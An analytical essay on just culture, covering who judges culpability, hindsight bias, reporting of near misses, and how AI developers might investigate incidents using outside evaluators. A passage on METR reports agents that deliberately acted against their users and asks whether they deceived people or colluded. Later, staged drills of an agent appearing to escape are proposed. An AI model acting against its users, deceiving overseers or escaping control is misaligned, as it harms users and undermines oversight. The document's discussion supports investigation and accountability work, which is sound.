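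Anthropic publicly supported the employee behind the Claude Code leak, which is close to what Dekker recommends, while xAI's public remark about its new recruit was nearly the opposite.

### Would repair protect the powerful?

Under this approach, an executive who set a reckless deadline could apologise to the injured company, listen to its complaints, promise to learn, and keep her job and bonus. Long, a safety blogger, writes that he is thankful just culture did not guide Australia's Royal Commission into child abuse. His example is extreme, but some wrongs do call for a public investigation, whether or not the people responsible are sorry.

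Punishment doesn't reliably reach powerful people, and an executive can avoid attention by dismissing an engineer. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues found that leaders feel pressure to look decisive after an incident, which tempts them to single out the person closest to it.

A properly run restorative process is more threatening to managers because a full account includes their decisions on staffing and deadlines, so they may try to stop it. *Scoping Review of Restorative Justice in Academics and Medicine* describes a company that saw good results from just culture but halted it when managers would have had to be open about decisions they were used to making in private.

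So an executive whose own decisions are in question should not control the process. The board or someone outside the company should convene it. The process should not replace any other inquiry. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues accept that a prosecution and a restorative process can run at the same time. A regulator could likewise fine a company that had already apologised. The injured party must also be free to refuse forgiveness, to sue and to speak publicly. Charlene Murphey's family did not have that last freedom, because a settlement barred them from discussing her death.

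Dekker's third question, about whose obligation it is, can also help hold powerful people accountable. An on-call responder can explain what happened and apologise, but only an executive can hire more people for weekend shifts or approve payment to an injured company. If the developer records each obligation with a name and a date, and shares the list with the injured party, that party can easily tell who has kept their word. An executive who accepts an obligation and then ignores it has a much weaker excuse than she had after the incident, because she knew what she had to do and by when.

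## Do judges of an incident agree on who is culpable?

Most responses to an incident require somebody to judge a colleague's conduct. An employer with a culpability test has to decide whether the conduct was reckless, and even one that prefers repair has to decide whether the person can safely return to the same job. If one manager would coach an engineer and another would dismiss her on the same facts, the result depends on who handles the case. A test that produces different answers for different managers can't be fair, though agreement doesn't prove that a judgement is right, since people can share a mistake.

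### George and the wrong tool

Sam Cromie and Franziska Bott examined this question among aviation maintenance staff in a study published in *Safety Science* in 2016. *Just Culture's shifting "line in the sand"*, a later presentation by Cromie, describes one of the scenarios staff were asked to judge. George, a junior technician, uses an unapproved tool and damages a part, costing the company $200,000. Staff choose between no discipline, a verbal warning, a written warning, a final written warning and dismissal.

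The scenario then adds five facts. The correct tool was expensive, so the company stocked only one. Another unit was using it, and George would have had to wait an hour. He had often seen senior colleagues use the unapproved tool. His manager's last words before leaving for a safety board meeting were that the task had "better be done when I get back". That morning, George had received a letter from his doctor about further tests on a lump on his head.

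Cromie concluded that staff reasoned in line with just culture, which presumably means they became more lenient as they learned about George's circumstances. But they started from different levels of discipline. Staff at some sites were harsher than staff at others, North American staff were harsher than Europeans, and newer employees were harsher than long-serving ones. Operational staff were also harsher than managers, which is a problem for Reason's idea of a jury of peers if employees expect such a jury to protect them.

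The starting level matters even if everyone responds to the facts the same way. Suppose two sites each reduce George's punishment by two steps after hearing the full story. He still gets a written warning at the site that started at dismissal, but nothing at the one that started at a written warning.

Cromie's slides do not give the number of participants or the size of the differences. The staff all worked for one company, and they picked a punishment directly instead of working through a decision tree. Asking them whether the approved procedure was workable might have brought the sites' judgments closer together, because nobody could have answered without finding out about the single tool. So the research is good evidence that people judge a case by different standards, but weaker evidence that a written test would fail to reconcile them.

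### How often two experts agree

*Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988) measured agreement more precisely, by having 42 anaesthetists review 48 reports from a national database. They agreed more often than expected by chance on whether the care was appropriate and whether there had been human error. Their type of practice and years of experience made no apparent difference, whereas length of service did in Cromie's research.

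Agreeing more often than chance would predict is a low standard, however. In a 1996 study by Karen Posner, Robert Caplan and Frederick Cheney, 30 pairs of anaesthetists reviewed 103 malpractice claims. Each reviewer independently rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge. The two reviewers in a pair agreed on 62 per cent of the claims.

Some of that agreement was luck. Researchers usually correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

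κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means that reviewers agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agree. These reviewers agreed on 62 per cent of claims, and chance alone would have produced agreement on about 40 per cent, so kappa was (0.62 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or about 0.37. Agreement is commonly called "substantial" only when kappa is above 0.6. The reviewers were judging care in their own specialty, which has a large body of accepted practice. People judging an AI developer's on-call staff would have much less guidance.

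An employer can get a more reliable judgement by averaging the answers of several judges. If the reliability of one judge is r, the reliability of the average of k independent judges is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). If r is roughly 0.37, the average has a reliability of 0.54 for two judges, 0.64 for three and 0.75 for five. The gain depends on the judges writing down their answers before they talk to each other. NHS England requires two people to apply its 2025 tool together, so its rule probably helps less than having them apply the tool separately and then compare answers.

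Adding judges makes a finding of culpability more accurate only when the judges make different errors. If they all share a bias, a panel of five will have that bias too, and will be more confident in its finding than a single judge would be.

### The same care, a different outcome

Knowing how a case ended pushes people's judgments in the same direction. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases in which a patient was harmed. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They randomly divided the original and altered cases into two sets and did not tell the anaesthetists the purpose of the study.

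Injury severity significantly affected the ratings in 15 of the 21 pairs. The share of "appropriate" ratings for the care fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one.

A permanent injury may be a sign that the care was worse than the written summary suggests, and real case files are often incomplete. That would justify looking for more information, but many of these reviewers criticised the care even though they could have answered "impossible to judge". A bigger limitation is that the reviewers relied on their own sense of reasonable practice. Caplan and colleagues did not test whether structured questions would have reduced the bias. None of the questions in the NHS tests is about how badly things turned out, which should help, though a manager who knows that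 a patient died may still find it harder to believe that a sensible colleague would have done the same.

That difficulty is hindsight bias, which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975. He gave people a description of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked them to estimate the chances of four possible endings. People who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. Another group, told that the Gurkhas had won, gave that ending 38 per cent, compared with 21 per cent among people who did not know the result.

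In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew the outcome to answer as if they did not. They still overestimated how likely it had been. Telling a panel to ignore hindsight is therefore unlikely to be enough. If the incident is not yet public, an AI developer would do better to give the panel a file that stops at the moment of the decision.

### Who gets disciplined

Experiments start with a case already chosen, but in a real organisation someone first decides whose conduct to examine. NHS records suggest that this choice has not been even-handed.

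According to figures published by NHS trusts in England, staff from ethnic minorities were 1.56 times as likely as white staff to enter a formal disciplinary process in 2016. The ratio fell to 1.24 in 2018, 1.14 in 2022 and 1.03, close to equal, in 2023. A 2019 report for the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, found that employers referred doctors from ethnic minorities to the council at more than twice the rate of white doctors.

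The just culture guide came rather late to explain the narrowing. NHS Improvement, which later merged with NHS England, published it in March 2018, after more than half of the fall had already happened. The older Incident Decision Tree had been available since the early 2000s, and a wide gap remained in 2016. Trusts did not have to use either, and the published figures themselves put pressure on them. The disciplinary figures also cover all kinds of misconduct, including many cases unrelated to patient safety. A checklist may have helped, but showing this would require comparing trusts that used one with similar trusts that did not.

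Unequal referral rates can arise even when managers judge the same conduct in the same way. In their report for the General Medical Council, Doyin Atewologun and Roger Kline identified earlier causes. Some doctors had a poor induction, worked in isolated posts or received little honest feedback because their managers avoided difficult conversations. A small problem that a manager would have settled informally with one doctor could grow into a formal referral for another. Applying a consistent culpability test at the end of this process would not remove the inequality.

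Differences by profession are harder to interpret. In 2003, the National Audit Office found that suspended doctors in the English NHS were away from work for an average of 47 weeks, and other suspended clinical staff for 19. Doctors had separate and slower procedures, so their longer suspensions are not evidence that hospitals judged them more harshly. More direct evidence comes from Marx, who found that hospital staff would hold a doctor and a nurse accountable in very different ways for the same lapse in hand hygiene, though this finding concerns attitudes and not actual discipline.

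Rank also affects who can face a regulator. For most of this period, a nurse who made an error on an understaffed ward could lose her registration, while the manager who had set the staffing level had no professional regulator unless clinically qualified. Staff at AI developers have no such regulator at any rank, so the employer's own decision matters more.

### Who draws the line

Dekker and the anthropologist James Nyce think that research on consistency misses the main problem. They argued in 2013 that people create culpability by describing an act in one way and not another, so even a careful test cannot detect it in the act itself. Someone has to decide whether a procedure was "workable" or which colleague counts as "comparable", and that person usually works for management. On this view, a decision tree can make an exercise of power look like a neutral procedure, and who has the authority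 to decide what is culpable matters more than where they draw the line.

In *Case Study*, a chapter of his book *Just Culture*, Dekker writes that whether a mistake counts as honest depends on "how the story of a mistake is told, and who tells it". Cromie's presentation gives the example of a high-speed train crash near Santiago de Compostela, Spain, in 2013. The driver had been travelling at twice the speed limit while on his mobile phone, and had reportedly boasted about how fast he drove. Four days after the crash, he faced 79 counts of homicide.

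Further details can change how culpable the driver seems. The speeds he had boasted about were normal and permitted on other parts of the line. The phone call came from the railway's own inspector and lasted 1 minute and 42 seconds, long enough for the train to travel more than 5.5 kilometres. Adif, the company that ran the track, had not installed technology that would have limited the train's speed, and its safety director was not charged until 2017. Two people could apply Reason's decision tree correctly and still disagree about the driver because one of them did not know these details.

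Cromie's conclusion is similar to Dekker's. He describes culpability as the product of a social process in which people frame an event as potentially blameworthy, gather information, write it down, interpret it and use it to discipline someone. Experiments with written scenarios cover only the last two steps, because all participants get the same facts.

The 1979 crash of an Air New Zealand sightseeing flight into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, which killed 257 people, shows how much the choice of investigator can matter. The country's chief inspector of air accidents blamed the pilots. A Royal Commission led by a judge, Peter Mahon, blamed the airline, which had changed the route in the aircraft's computer without telling the crew. According to an article on the aviation safety website SKYbrary, the state owned the airline and the prime minister and the transport minister both held shares in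 it, so the public had reason to distrust the chief inspector's finding.

Mahon was independent but still made mistakes. He also accused airline staff of an organised cover-up, and in 1983 the Privy Council, then New Zealand's highest court, held that he had no proper evidence for this and had not given them a fair chance to respond. Independent investigators therefore also need rules on evidence and fair hearings.

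That is part of the reply to Dekker and Nyce. Dekker's *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures* gives the usual case for a clear line, which is that if all conduct is tolerated, people have little reason to act prudently or report their mistakes, and the public loses protection. A better reply accepts Dekker's point about power. Managers will draw a line whether or not they write it down, since almost every employer would dismiss someone for sabotage. Unlike a standard that exists only in a manager's head, a written test lets an accused engineer at least point to the question about workable procedures and demand an answer. It also lets her lawyer compare her case with others, and lets a researcher count who fails the test and who passes.

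A flawed written test therefore seems better than an unwritten one, as long as the employer also records why it investigated one person and not another. Dekker and Nyce are still right that a test cannot correct for facts that nobody collected, and the people who decide which facts to collect may have reason to leave some out.

### Who should judge at an AI developer?

A line manager is the obvious choice to judge an incident because she understands the work and can act quickly. But she may have written the instructions that the engineer followed or set the deadline that made him hurry. If so, she is a witness, and her own conduct may need examining.

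A panel from other teams would be more independent. It should include someone who knows the technical work, someone from personnel and at least one person from outside the company, and each member should write down an answer before the panel meets. Having three to five members would remove much of the kind of random disagreement that Posner and her colleagues found. The panel would still depend on the company for evidence, and employees may hesitate to criticise an executive who decides their bonuses.

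The board is better placed to judge executives. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said it was regularly briefing the board's Safety and Security Committee on its new controls and how they affected research. But a committee that relies on executives for its briefings will find it hard to judge them, and directors may themselves have approved the timetable that caused the incident. The committee would need its own investigators, with direct access to logs and staff.

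Outsiders have the least to lose from an embarrassing finding. In July 2026, METR proposed that independent researchers lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least review them in depth, according to The Decoder. METR had recently counted 44 incidents in which agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

Investigators would first ask which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed, and whether the agents deceived people, colluded or would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the root cause, asking whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR thinks the investigation could take weeks or months, with a narrower inquiry first to establish the basic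 facts.

Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, search the training data and interview staff. In a more thorough inquiry, they might also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed.

The proposal is much more about why a model misbehaved than about who at the company was at fault. Someone using METR's questions could trace an attack to a faulty training task without asking who approved the task or who ignored an alert. Still, a separate panel with access to staff and full records would have most of what it needed to identify those people.

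### What the developers have agreed to

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research study its agents for six days, but did not let them study its own investigation. Anthropic offered more access after its own incidents, signing an eight-week agreement with METR that can be extended if both sides agree. METR can look at transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic says it will give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

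Both companies have since accepted outside evaluators on a more permanent basis. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, and that it was in early discussions with Hugging Face about a similar role. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, OpenAI brought in METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce to assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols cover conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and disputes.

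NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman had said he would grant "employee level" access, but that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Many safety researchers told NPR that the pilot fell far short of what OpenAI had promised.

Control over publication is another problem, even where access is good. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it redacted nothing. The next month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could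 still publish its main conclusions and say what kinds of evidence were missing.

That may be an acceptable compromise for a study of research speed, but it would be much less acceptable for a finding that an engineer was reckless or an executive was blameless, because outsiders could not tell whether the evidence supported it. A developer that wants outsiders to judge its staff should let a court-appointed expert or a regulator see the full file, even if the public cannot.

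The most sensible arrangement is probably for outsiders to establish the facts, a mixed panel to judge employees and independent directors to judge executives. METR's staff are experts on models, and nothing in its proposal suggests that they want to run disciplinary hearings. Engineers might also be less willing to talk to METR if they thought it would help decide whether they kept their jobs.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

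Researchers could find out fairly cheaply whether a written test makes judgements more consistent. They could prepare 30 case files from incidents at several AI developers and recruit 300 judges, including managers, engineers, security staff and outsiders. If each judged ten cases, every case would receive about 100 judgements.

The researchers would randomly assign half the judges to use a written test and half to rely on their own judgement. They would also randomly vary three details: whether the incident ended in serious harm, whether the person was junior or senior, and whether the person's name suggested a particular ethnic background. Some judges in each group would not learn the outcome.

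If the written test raised kappa from about 0.4 to above 0.6 and reduced the effect of the outcome from about 30 percentage points to under 10, it would be hard to argue that the test only disguised managers' preferences. If both groups disagreed equally often and were equally harsh on junior staff, developers would have little reason to trust the test.

Dekker and Nyce could fairly object that everyone in this experiment would get the same facts. To address this, several developers could stage realistic drills in which an agent appears to escape and on-call staff must respond. Two teams would then investigate each drill separately, starting from the raw logs and their own interviews, and apply the same test. If they regularly blamed different people, the problem would lie largely in how investigators gather and describe the facts, and improving the wording of the test's questions would not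 solve it. Staff would probably speak more freely after a drill than when their jobs were at risk, so investigators of real incidents would probably agree less often.

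## Does blame reduce the reporting of near misses?

Staff who fear for their jobs may tell investigators less, or may not report an incident at all. Near misses are the easiest incidents to keep quiet about because they leave little for anyone else to find. Most of the evidence suggests that blame suppresses reporting, but that evidence is weaker than people in patient safety often assume, and nobody has a good estimate of how large the effect is.

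### Why report counts mislead

Suppose hospital staff have 100 near misses in a year and report 10 per cent of them, so the safety team receives 10 reports. The next year the hospital is safer and staff trust it more, so they have 80 near misses and report 40 per cent of them, which makes 32 reports. Reports have more than tripled while near misses have fallen by a fifth, and a manager who looked only at the number of reports would think the hospital had become much more dangerous. If a new manager then frightened staff into reporting 10 per cent again, the number of reports would drop to 8, although patients would be no safer.

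The number of reports also depends on how busy a hospital is. In 2025 health facilities in Pennsylvania filed 326,672 safety reports, 3.6 per cent more than the year before. But the hospitals' preliminary rate fell slightly, to 32.0 reports per 1,000 days that patients spent there. Neither figure shows whether staff had fewer mishaps or reported a smaller share of them.

To tell a change in reporting from a change in the number of incidents, researchers need another way of finding incidents. The inspector general of the US health department had doctors review the records of Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. The hospitals' reporting systems had captured only about 14 per cent of the events that harmed these patients. Near misses are harder to check because they rarely appear in a patient's record. As a rough substitute, researchers can compare reports of near misses with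 reports of serious injuries, which are hard to hide. If reports of near misses rise while reports of serious injuries stay level, staff have probably become more open.

### The reporter's choice

Imagine an engineer who discovers that she left a test machine connected to the internet overnight. Nothing went wrong, she has closed the connection, and nobody else knows. If she considers only her own interests, she will report it when

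t + qD < pS

Here t is her loss from the time spent reporting, q is the chance that reporting leads to discipline, and D is how much she would lose from that discipline. If she says nothing, p is the chance that somebody finds out, and S is how much she would lose from being caught hiding it.

Suppose the paperwork takes $200 worth of her time, and she sees a one-in-ten chance of a warning that would cost her $20,000 in lost pay. The expected cost of reporting is $200 + $2,000 = $2,200. If she hid the mistake and the company found out, she would lose her job, which would cost her $60,000, but the chance of that is 2 per cent. The expected cost of hiding it is $1,200, so she keeps quiet.

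Her employer could change her mind by reducing the chance of discipline to below 5 per cent, or by checking its logs well enough to raise the chance of discovery above about 3.7 per cent. It could also threaten a harsher penalty for concealment, but that would have to cost her more than $110,000.

After a serious accident, she would almost certainly be found out. Staying silent would then cost her about $60,000, and she would do better to report even if she were sure to get the warning. So if blame reduces reporting, it should reduce reports of near misses the most.

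Real people are less calculating. Many report because they think it is right or want the problem fixed, and others keep quiet out of embarrassment, which no disciplinary policy can remove.

### Eight hospital units

In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, joined a study of medication errors in hospitals. She expected to find fewer errors in units with better leadership and teamwork. Instead, across eight units, detected errors were more common where staff rated their unit and its nurse manager more highly, according to *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Psych Safety's summary of her 1996 paper. CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior* reports that the highest rate was more than ten times the lowest.

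Edmondson suspected that staff in the better units were simply more willing to reveal errors. She brought in a second researcher to observe and interview staff, without telling him what she had found or suspected. In the two units with the most reported errors, nurses described mistakes as natural and normal to document. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse from a more punitive unit who said that after an error she was made to feel "like a two-year-old who had been bad".

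Blinding the second researcher made his observations more credible, but the sample was very small. With only eight units, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The better units might also have treated sicker patients, who need more drugs and so give staff more opportunities for error. Edmondson concluded that the detected error rate depends on both the errors people make and their willingness to report them, and that willingness may matter more when errors have serious consequences. Her study is a good reason to distrust raw counts, but an employer can't use it to predict how many more reports it would receive if it stopped punishing people.

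She also found that units in the same hospital differed, depending largely on particular doctors and nurse managers. An engineer deciding whether to report might likewise think more about her own team lead than about company policy.

### What staff surveys measure

In the 2025 staff survey for England's health service, 86 per cent of staff at NHS trusts agreed that their organisation encouraged them to report errors, near misses and incidents (NHS, 2026). Only 59 per cent agreed that it treated the staff involved fairly. Neither figure has changed by more than about one percentage point since 2022. The survey received more than 750,000 responses from trusts. About a third of staff had seen an error, near miss or incident in the previous month that could have hurt someone.

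Patient Safety Learning, a British charity, describes this as a significant disconnect between what organisations tell their staff and how staff expect to be treated. It points out that nearly 41 per cent could not say with confidence that they would be treated fairly. That group includes people who neither agreed nor disagreed, so the figure does not show that 41 per cent expect unfair treatment.

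American figures look similar. In a 2024 survey by the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), 64 per cent of respondents answered positively about fair treatment, learning from mistakes and support for the staff involved, according to AONL's *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*. The survey covered 284,036 people at 445 hospitals and was still the latest in June 2026. But hospitals choose whether to submit results, and AHRQ's *SOPS Hospital Database* states that the data do not represent all US hospitals.

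These questions are about fairness, not whether anyone kept quiet. *Knowledge and Attitudes Regarding Medication Errors among Nurses*, a survey at large hospitals in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, asked about reporting more directly. Between 50 and 60 per cent of the nurses agreed with not reporting an error for reasons such as blame, their manager's reaction or the risk of a lawsuit, while between 35 and 47 per cent disagreed. Nurses who agreed had not necessarily hidden an error, although any who had might be reluctant to admit it.

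In 2020, Jonathan Burlison and colleagues used survey answers from more than 200,000 American hospital staff to test which attitudes go with more reporting. Staff who thought they got good feedback about errors were the most likely to say that their colleagues reported events often. The link with a non-punitive response to errors was weaker. But each person supplied both answers, and someone who dislikes their manager may give low marks for everything. Press Ganey, a company that sells surveys to hospitals, reported in 2026 that high-trust organisations were 50 to 80 per cent more likely to outperform on key safety outcomes, but good managers could produce both the trust and the outcomes.

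### Trials and programmes

The most useful trial, which Sue Evans and colleagues published in 2007, compared ten hospital units in South Australia that received a package of changes with ten that did not. The package included training, a one-page form, a telephone line, the option of reporting anonymously, and better feedback. Ward staff who received it filed about 60 more reports per 10,000 days of patient care than those in the control units, and emergency department staff filed about 40 more per 10,000 visits. Anonymous reports also rose, which suggests that some people had been afraid to give their names.

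The researchers did not assign the units at random, and they made all the changes at once. The results would look the same whether nurses had stayed silent because the old form took half an hour or because they feared their managers. The trial therefore shows that an employer can increase reporting, but not how much of the increase comes from removing blame.

There is less evidence on just culture itself. Reports at Mersey Care were already rising before its new policy, and the Gold Coast survey did not establish whether staff reported more. Marc Edwards found in 2018 that most of the American hospitals he surveyed had adopted just culture, yet hospital staff nationally still rated their employers' response to error poorly. No published trial seems to have randomly assigned workplaces to a just culture policy and then counted near misses.

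Tahira Probst and colleagues (2008) measured how many injuries 38 contractors on a large building project had failed to log. They compared the injury logs that each firm had to keep for the US safety regulator with separate medical records from the project's shared insurance scheme. Firms with a poor safety climate had left out 81 per cent of the injuries they should have logged, compared with 47 per cent for firms with a good one.

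In this study the researchers knew roughly how many injuries had happened, whereas Edmondson did not know how many errors had. But "safety climate" covers much more than blame, and these were injuries, not near misses. The firms also had their own reasons to keep their reported injury rates low, so some of the under-reporting may have been by managers rather than workers.

### Denmark's two reporting laws

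Denmark changed its law on reporting incidents for air traffic controllers before it did so for nurses. A 2001 act required aviation staff to report incidents, protected them from punishment for what they reported, and made it an offence to reveal a reporter's identity. Reports from controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year.

The number of reports rose sixtyfold, but many of the new ones covered minor events that air traffic controllers had never been expected to report. Reports of one serious type of event, two aircraft getting too close to each other, rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50. This threefold rise is a better guide to how much controllers had been leaving out.

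The Danish parliament unanimously passed a similar law for hospitals in 2003, which took effect in January 2004. *The Danish patient safety experience* (Lundgaard, Raboel and colleagues, 2005) explains that front-line staff had to report medication errors, events during surgery and other serious events, including near misses. Hospital owners had to act on the reports and then pass them to the National Board of Health without names. Staff could also report anonymously, though most chose not to.

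According to the clause quoted by the Health Foundation, a British charity, staff cannot face discipline from their employer, action by the health authorities or criminal sanctions as a result of reporting an event. They can still be disciplined over the event itself if, for example, the patient complains, but the law keeps their report away from the people who handle complaints and discipline.

Danish staff filed 5,740 reports in 2004, when the National Board of Health had expected about 3,000. This is encouraging, but the forecast may have been too low, and Copenhagen's hospitals already had their own reporting system, where reports had been rising since 2002. Both Danish laws also introduced a duty to report along with the protection, so we cannot tell from the increases which of these persuaded people to report.

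It is unclear whether the increase in reports made patients safer. Jensen, Christensen and colleagues (2010) reviewed the literature and interviewed key people for *Patient safety in a health technology assessment perspective*. They found no evidence that the act had improved safety, despite the substantial resources spent on it. Lundgaard and colleagues had already warned that the national authorities were producing few recommendations from the reports.

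Even so, Danish patient-safety specialists think the protection is worth defending. The Danish Society for Patient Safety (PS!, 2025) describes a "massive" fight in the autumn of 2024 to keep reporting free of sanctions and to save the national database, which the government had included in a plan to cut 1,000 state jobs. The database is now moving to the country's regions.

### The American aviation waiver

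In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, started a national reporting programme the following April. Pilots had reason not to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so within months the FAA arranged for NASA to receive the reports. The early promise of immunity was broader than today's, but the FAA came to think it was hindering enforcement and narrowed it in 1979.

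The current terms are in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The FAA will not impose a fine or suspend a licence for a violation if all of these conditions hold:

1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct that shows a lack of qualification or competence.
3. The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
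4. The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The waiver removes the penalty, but the FAA can still record that the pilot broke the rules. Air traffic controllers have a separate programme.

A second protection covers the report itself. The FAA may not use a report in an enforcement action unless it concerns a crime or an accident, though the agency can act on evidence from other sources. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, without removing the names. For all other reports, NASA removes the identifying details and returns the strip bearing the reporter's name, which the reporter keeps as proof of filing. NASA keeps no copy of the strip. According to the FAA, NASA has never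 breached a reporter's confidentiality. NASA says most of its analysts have worked in aviation, and they include pilots and retired controllers and mechanics.

NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, which shows that people will report in large numbers without a promise of complete immunity. The terms are also easy to predict, because a pilot can check the date and her own record before she files, and she usually knows whether she broke the rule on purpose. A nurse can't know in advance whether her manager will decide that a colleague might have done the same.

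The number of reports does not measure the waiver's effect, however, because there is no comparison group and some airlines also forward reports from their own programmes. The waiver probably also affects which events people report. A pilot who thinks a controller saw her mistake has more to gain from filing than one who is sure nobody noticed, because the report works like insurance. NASA may therefore receive a disproportionate number of reports about events that somebody else could have reported. It also does not fully analyse every report, and according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20 per cent go into its database.

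### After the Vaught verdict

Nursing organisations feared that RaDonda Vaught's conviction in March 2022 would discourage reporting. Nurses who spoke to Fortune (2022) expected their colleagues to report fewer errors, and even fewer near misses.

For *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*, Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight nurses at one American teaching hospital between May and July 2022. All of them thought the publicity might affect whether nurses reported errors promptly. Some had faced discipline, or the threat of it, over small mistakes that nobody would have noticed if they had kept quiet. Some also said they would no longer accept spoken orders from doctors, even if patients had to wait for written ones.

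Dekeseredy and colleagues write that the nurses "confirmed" the profession's concerns, but their study shows only that some nurses were afraid. The researchers recruited through posters and personal contacts, so nurses with strong feelings may have been more likely to take part. Nobody counted the hospital's error reports before and after the verdict. Paradiso (2022), in *Rebuilding trust in just culture*, also writes that nurses were already worried about taking the blame for systemic errors before the conviction.

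Researchers may be able to get better evidence from Kentucky, which in March 2024 gave health workers immunity from criminal liability for unintentional harm, with exceptions for wilful or malicious conduct. They could compare reporting there with reporting in neighbouring states over the same years.

### Hadiza Bawa-Garba

In the British case, Jack Adcock, a six-year-old with Down's syndrome and a heart condition, died at Leicester Royal Infirmary on 18 February 2011. He had arrived that morning with vomiting, diarrhoea and difficulty breathing. He had pneumonia, which led to sepsis, but Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician who had recently returned from maternity leave, thought he had a stomach infection and was dehydrated.

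Bawa-Garba gave Jack fluids and ordered blood tests and an X-ray, and he seemed to improve. The hospital's computer system failed, which delayed the blood results for hours. The X-ray was ready at about half past twelve, but nobody told her, and she did not look at it until about three. Jack received antibiotics an hour later. Bawa-Garba was covering for absent colleagues, and the consultant in charge was teaching in another city until late afternoon. She then told the consultant about Jack's worrying blood results but did not ask him to examine the boy, and he did not.

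She had left Jack's usual heart medicine off his chart but had not made clear that he shouldn't have it. He received a dose that evening and his heart stopped about an hour later. During the resuscitation she confused him with another child, who had a do-not-resuscitate order, and briefly told the team to stop. Experts thought the interruption made no difference to the outcome.

In November 2015 a jury convicted Bawa-Garba of gross negligence manslaughter, and she received a suspended prison sentence. A nurse, Isabel Amaro, received the same sentence. In 2017 a medical tribunal suspended Bawa-Garba for a year rather than striking her off, partly because of wider failings at the hospital. The General Medical Council (GMC) thought this was too lenient and persuaded the High Court to strike her off in January 2018. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in August, and she later returned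 to practice under supervision.

Trainee doctors in Britain have to write reflections on their work, including their mistakes. Many came to believe that prosecutors had used Bawa-Garba's reflections against her, although the Medical Protection Society, which had supported her defence, said that her training portfolio was not part of the evidence before the jury. In March 2018, representatives of Britain's family doctors voted in favour of advising colleagues to stop writing reflections until better safeguards were in place.

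A government review led by Norman Williams, a former president of the Royal College of Surgeons, recommended in June 2018 that the GMC lose the power to demand doctors' reflections when investigating them. The GMC promised not to ask for them, but it could not promise that the courts wouldn't. Guidance published that September told doctors to anonymise their notes and concentrate on what they had learned, without recording every detail of the event. This protects the writer, but a safety team may need the missing details.

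This is good evidence that doctors became wary, and that a false belief about how employers or courts use people's words can do as much damage as a true one. It is weaker evidence about incident reporting, because a reflection is part of a doctor's training, whereas an incident report goes to the hospital. Reports to England's national incident system, about two million a year, continued to rise. But nurses file most of them, so doctors could have reported much less without noticeably changing the total.

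### Laboratories and airlines

For *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories*, Vijayan (2025) interviewed 15 people who worked with infectious agents and five who worked in aviation. Only two of the laboratory workers said their managers encouraged reporting. One had no reporting system, and the other 12 said people reported only serious incidents.

One worker skipped safety goggles while retrieving HIV samples, and the vials burst and splashed the worker's eyes. The worker was so afraid of a scolding that it took a long argument from a colleague to persuade them to report the accident and get medical help. Another worker felt a needle scratch through a glove while handling the dengue virus, found no mark on the skin and said nothing, although the rules required a report. In a third case, senior staff had taught newcomers to skip weighing the tubes before loading a centrifuge, and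 when the machine exploded, everyone blamed the last person to use it.

The aviation workers described routine reporting with little fear, but one recalled that in the early 1990s, controllers who made a serious mistake joined the "30-day club". Their employer kept radar and voice recordings for 30 days, and the controllers said nothing until the recordings were gone. Aircraft now transmit so much data that, as another worker put it, "we might as well report it". This means p in the inequality has risen, so aviation's openness may owe as much to surveillance as to just culture.

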